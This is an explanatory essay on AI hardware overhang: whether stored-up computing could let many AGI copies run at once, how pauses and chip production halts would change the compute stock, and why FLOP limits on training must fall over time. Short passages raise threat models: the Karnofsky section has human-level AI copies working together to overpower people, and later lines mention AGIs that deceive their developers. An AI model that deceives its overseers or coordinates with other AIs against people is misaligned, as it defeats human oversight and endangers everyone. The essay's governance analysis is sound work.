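Sandberg supports the first premise by noting that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, while AI had improved far less. He doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could match 1,000 people working for ten years.

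If existing hardware is already enough, then the longer the software takes, the more hardware will be available to run it. Suppose a project could afford to run one human-level AI in 2030, but nobody writes the program until 2045. If price-performance doubles every two years, the same budget would by then run about 180 copies. They could all start work on better AI at once, and society would have had little warning.

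If hardware is the bottleneck, the first AGI arrives as soon as someone can afford to run it. Little computing power is then left to run more copies, so the pace of hardware growth limits later progress. Sandberg concludes that AGI will arrive either early and gradually or late and suddenly, and that a late, gradual arrival is hard to argue for. He suggests preparing for a late breakthrough, perhaps by slowing Moore's law, but asks who would want to do that.

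### How well has the argument aged?

The first premise looks much weaker now than in 2010. More computing power has been a main cause of better AI, and some of the most important algorithms were valuable largely because they made good use of it. Capabilities have also improved fairly steadily, rather than in one breakthrough after decades of disappointment.

Hardware kept improving, but it didn't pile up unused. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing. We would expect a chip shortage on the early and gradual path. The shortage doesn't rule out an overhang, though, because a company can quickly switch chips from answering customers' questions to running an AGI.

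The argument also leaves out the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Training GPT-3 took as much computing as running one copy at the speed of speech for about 10,000 years. If a developer trained such a model in three months, the same chips could then run 40,000 copies at once. For a brain-sized network trained in the usual way over nine months, the figure would be about 270 million. So even if an AGI arrived as early as the hardware allowed, its developer could still run an enormous number of copies.

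Those copies would be dangerous even if none was smarter than a person. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they worked together against us.

It is less clear whether more hardware would also make each copy smarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) leaves the question open, but considers a hypothetical in which each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. Being 20 points above the smartest human might be enough to solve problems that thousands of scientists have failed to solve, even though 20 points sounds like a small gain for twice the hardware.

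Byrnes still expects something close to the late and sudden path. He thinks LLMs will never become AGI, and that a different kind of AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability with 30 person-years of work or less. In 2025, he compared the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an LLM, proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Their proof makes it more likely that LLMs could help find the method Byrnes has in mind, though it doesn't show that LLMs can become AGI. If they do help find it, the change could be sudden without being late.

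### Does a pause store up computing?

The same reasoning leads to a common objection to pausing AI. If governments ban large training runs for several years while factories keep making better chips, developers will have far more computing power when the ban ends. They might then make several years' progress in a few months, which could be more dangerous than steady progress.

The objection applies to a pause in training, but much less to a halt in chip production. The table shows how the world's stock of AI computing would change over three years, assuming it would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, with better designs contributing a factor of 1.4 to that growth.

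| Policy | Stock after three years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Training pause only | About 18 times |
| Training pause and design freeze | About 6 times |
| Training pause and production halt | 0.7 to 1 times |

The lower figure in the last row assumes that 10% of chips wear out each year. After such a halt, factories would need time to restart, so new chips would arrive gradually. Developers could still have accumulated better algorithms during the halt, unless governments had also restricted research.

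The hardwired pause stops the growth of computing power for training but lets inference-only chips accumulate for ten years. Chips with one model's parameters built into their circuits couldn't run a new AGI. More flexible inference chips might, and the world could then run many more copies of it than it could today.

Stockpiled computing power isn't always harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose AI creates some risk for as long as it remains at each level of ability. An early pause adds time at a fairly safe level, but computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start avoids about seven times as much exposure to risk as it adds.

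That result depends on how risk changes with speed. If moving through the dangerous levels twice as fast more than doubles the risk per month, catching up quickly could increase the total risk. People who worry about an overhang mostly expect this, because faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes.

Growth in computing power also makes a pause harder to maintain. In a model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a trailing developer would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause that everyone obeys, but less than six months after the pause had lasted 24 months. The 12-month figure is an assumption, but doubling the length of the model's period of rapid AI progress barely changes the decline. Inspectors would then have about half as much time to catch a developer that cheats. Halting hardware production would remove one of the main reasons the catch-up time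 shrinks.

### Does a dollar buy 64 times as much after three years?

In an online debate about pauses, one participant claimed that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause as before it. The participant reasoned that the RTX 4090 was four times as good at inference as the card before it, so three more generations in three years would multiply performance by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

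For this claim to be right, price-performance would have to rise fourfold every year, or 64-fold over three years. At 1.4-fold a year, a dollar buys about 2.7 times as much after three years. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year gives 3.3 times, with a range of about 2.5 to 4.6. Even if the recent doubling each year continued, the gain would be only eightfold. Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, so the claim requires a larger gain in three years than buyers got in about nine.

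The first of the three predicted generations has also arrived. The RTX 5090 has only slightly more peak 8-bit performance than the 4090.

The same participant then multiplied 64 by another 64 for better algorithms and by eight for higher spending, which makes the largest training run about 32,000 times as big in effective compute. With 1.4-fold gains in price-performance and threefold gains in algorithms, the total is:

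2.7 × 27 × 8 ≈ 590

If algorithms improved only 1.73-fold a year because researchers couldn't do large training runs, the jump after a pause would be about 110-fold. Without a pause, effective compute at the frontier would have grown about 1,200-fold in three years at the recent rate of 10.7-fold a year. The jump would therefore be smaller than the growth the pause prevented, but much of it could come at once. That is still a serious concern, and it doesn't depend on the figure of 64.

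### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for similar cases. In such a case, an outside event would interrupt a steady trend, and the interruption would be followed by rapid growth back to the old trend.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Few people were spending much money on the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have used a jet engine sooner and avoided the sudden jump.

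Fibre-optic cables fit the overhang pattern better on a graph, but their progress paused for a technical reason, since the next design needed three changes at once. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considers the US navy between the world wars. That navy's growth looks somewhat similar, but the growth of other great powers' navies doesn't.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, in 1974 scientists temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Investors and researchers may also leave a field during a ban. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for a component, that component will probably improve more slowly.

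The last reason is important for AI because AI companies buy most of the advanced chips that would make up an overhang. But if a pause still let companies sell access to existing models, they would keep buying chips to run them. A reader also replied to AI Impacts that research is the bottleneck for many technologies, whereas for AI it may be computing, which would keep getting cheaper. Because of these differences, the historical record is only moderate evidence about AI. Still, it suggests that people who expect a sudden jump should explain why investment, talent and chip production would all continue through a ban.

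### Is it too late to avoid an overhang?

Some people conclude from the overhang argument that developers should build AGI soon, before more chips exist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less spare computing power.

Byrnes replies that it has long been too late for this. If an AGI needs at most 10^14 FLOP/s, the chips sold by mid-2026 could run about 600 million copies, counting operations alone. Another year of growth at the recent rate would make that about 1.6 billion. Either number of copies would be enough to transform the world or take it over, so hurrying would gain little and leave one year less for safety research.

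His reply is less convincing if AGI needs much more computing. If each copy needed 10^21 FLOP/s, the same chips could run about 60 copies, and a few more years of production would make a large difference. But the argument for hurrying is weak then too, because halting chip production would also prevent the overhang, without bringing AGI closer.

### Why limits set in FLOP have to fall

Many proposals would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, because regulators can measure computing more easily than they can predict how dangerous a model will be. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which set such a limit. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

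A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years a developer can train an equally capable model with 1/g^t of the compute. The limit has to fall at the same rate to keep such models out of reach. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which 16 H100s can perform in about three days.

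Eventually the limit would have to cover ordinary computers. Suppose each limit in the table is just below what it would take to train a dangerous model today. The other columns give the time until one RTX 4090, running for a year at a third of its peak speed, could train that model.

| Limit today | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises 1.73-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.5 years | 9 years |
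| 10^25 FLOP | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10.8 years | 22 years |

*The Closing Window* cites estimates of algorithmic progress as high as 60-fold a year. At that rate, even the longest wait in the table would be under three years. The table does not account for the card's limited memory, which could lengthen the wait.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting training runs to 10^24 FLOP, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. This limit is a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in mid-2025, and 1/500 of that used for Grok 4. Inspectors would monitor legal runs above 10^22 FLOP, partly to learn how quickly algorithms were still improving and adjust the limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the European Commission can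 already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval.

A lower limit applies to more people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that regulators will have to either monitor more hardware over time or monitor a lot of it from the start. A lower limit also does not affect existing models, which developers can still fine-tune, distil or run for longer.

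Governments could instead try to slow improvement in algorithms by limiting experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations and found that nine had taken a negligible amount of computing. For the others, the amount had grown about 2.5-fold a year. A limit on experiments would therefore obstruct many of the improvements researchers now look for, but a person with a good idea and a few chips could still make progress.

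### Delay isn't safety

Even if existing hardware is enough for AGI, we can't conclude from this that an AGI would be safe or unsafe. The same chips could run an AGI that does what its developers intend or one that deceives them. Which one they run depends on whether developers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals they want it to have.

A delay gives people more time to solve that problem, but it helps only if they use that time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a pause during which computing doesn't grow. In its model, without progress on safety, the pause only adds risk, because the world spends longer with the existing AI systems and then takes the same steps as before.

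More time also doesn't help all safety research equally. A ban on training leaves researchers without newer models to study, so they might miss problems that appear only in more capable systems. Byrnes wants AGI to come later because he thinks researchers are nowhere near ready for it. But he expects the AI that replaces LLMs to be much more prone to deception, so years spent making LLMs safe might not be enough.

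*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a long moratorium may be the only way to get enough time, and proposes lifting it only when people have justified confidence that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo takes a similar view in an August 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, though not in three months, and he doesn't expect people to solve it in time. His Plan A would let a pause continue indefinitely if the problem remained unsolved.

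A pause with no fixed end is hard to maintain with controls that weaken every year. If 10,000 hidden chips could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training after two to nine years, alignment researchers would have about that long to finish their work.
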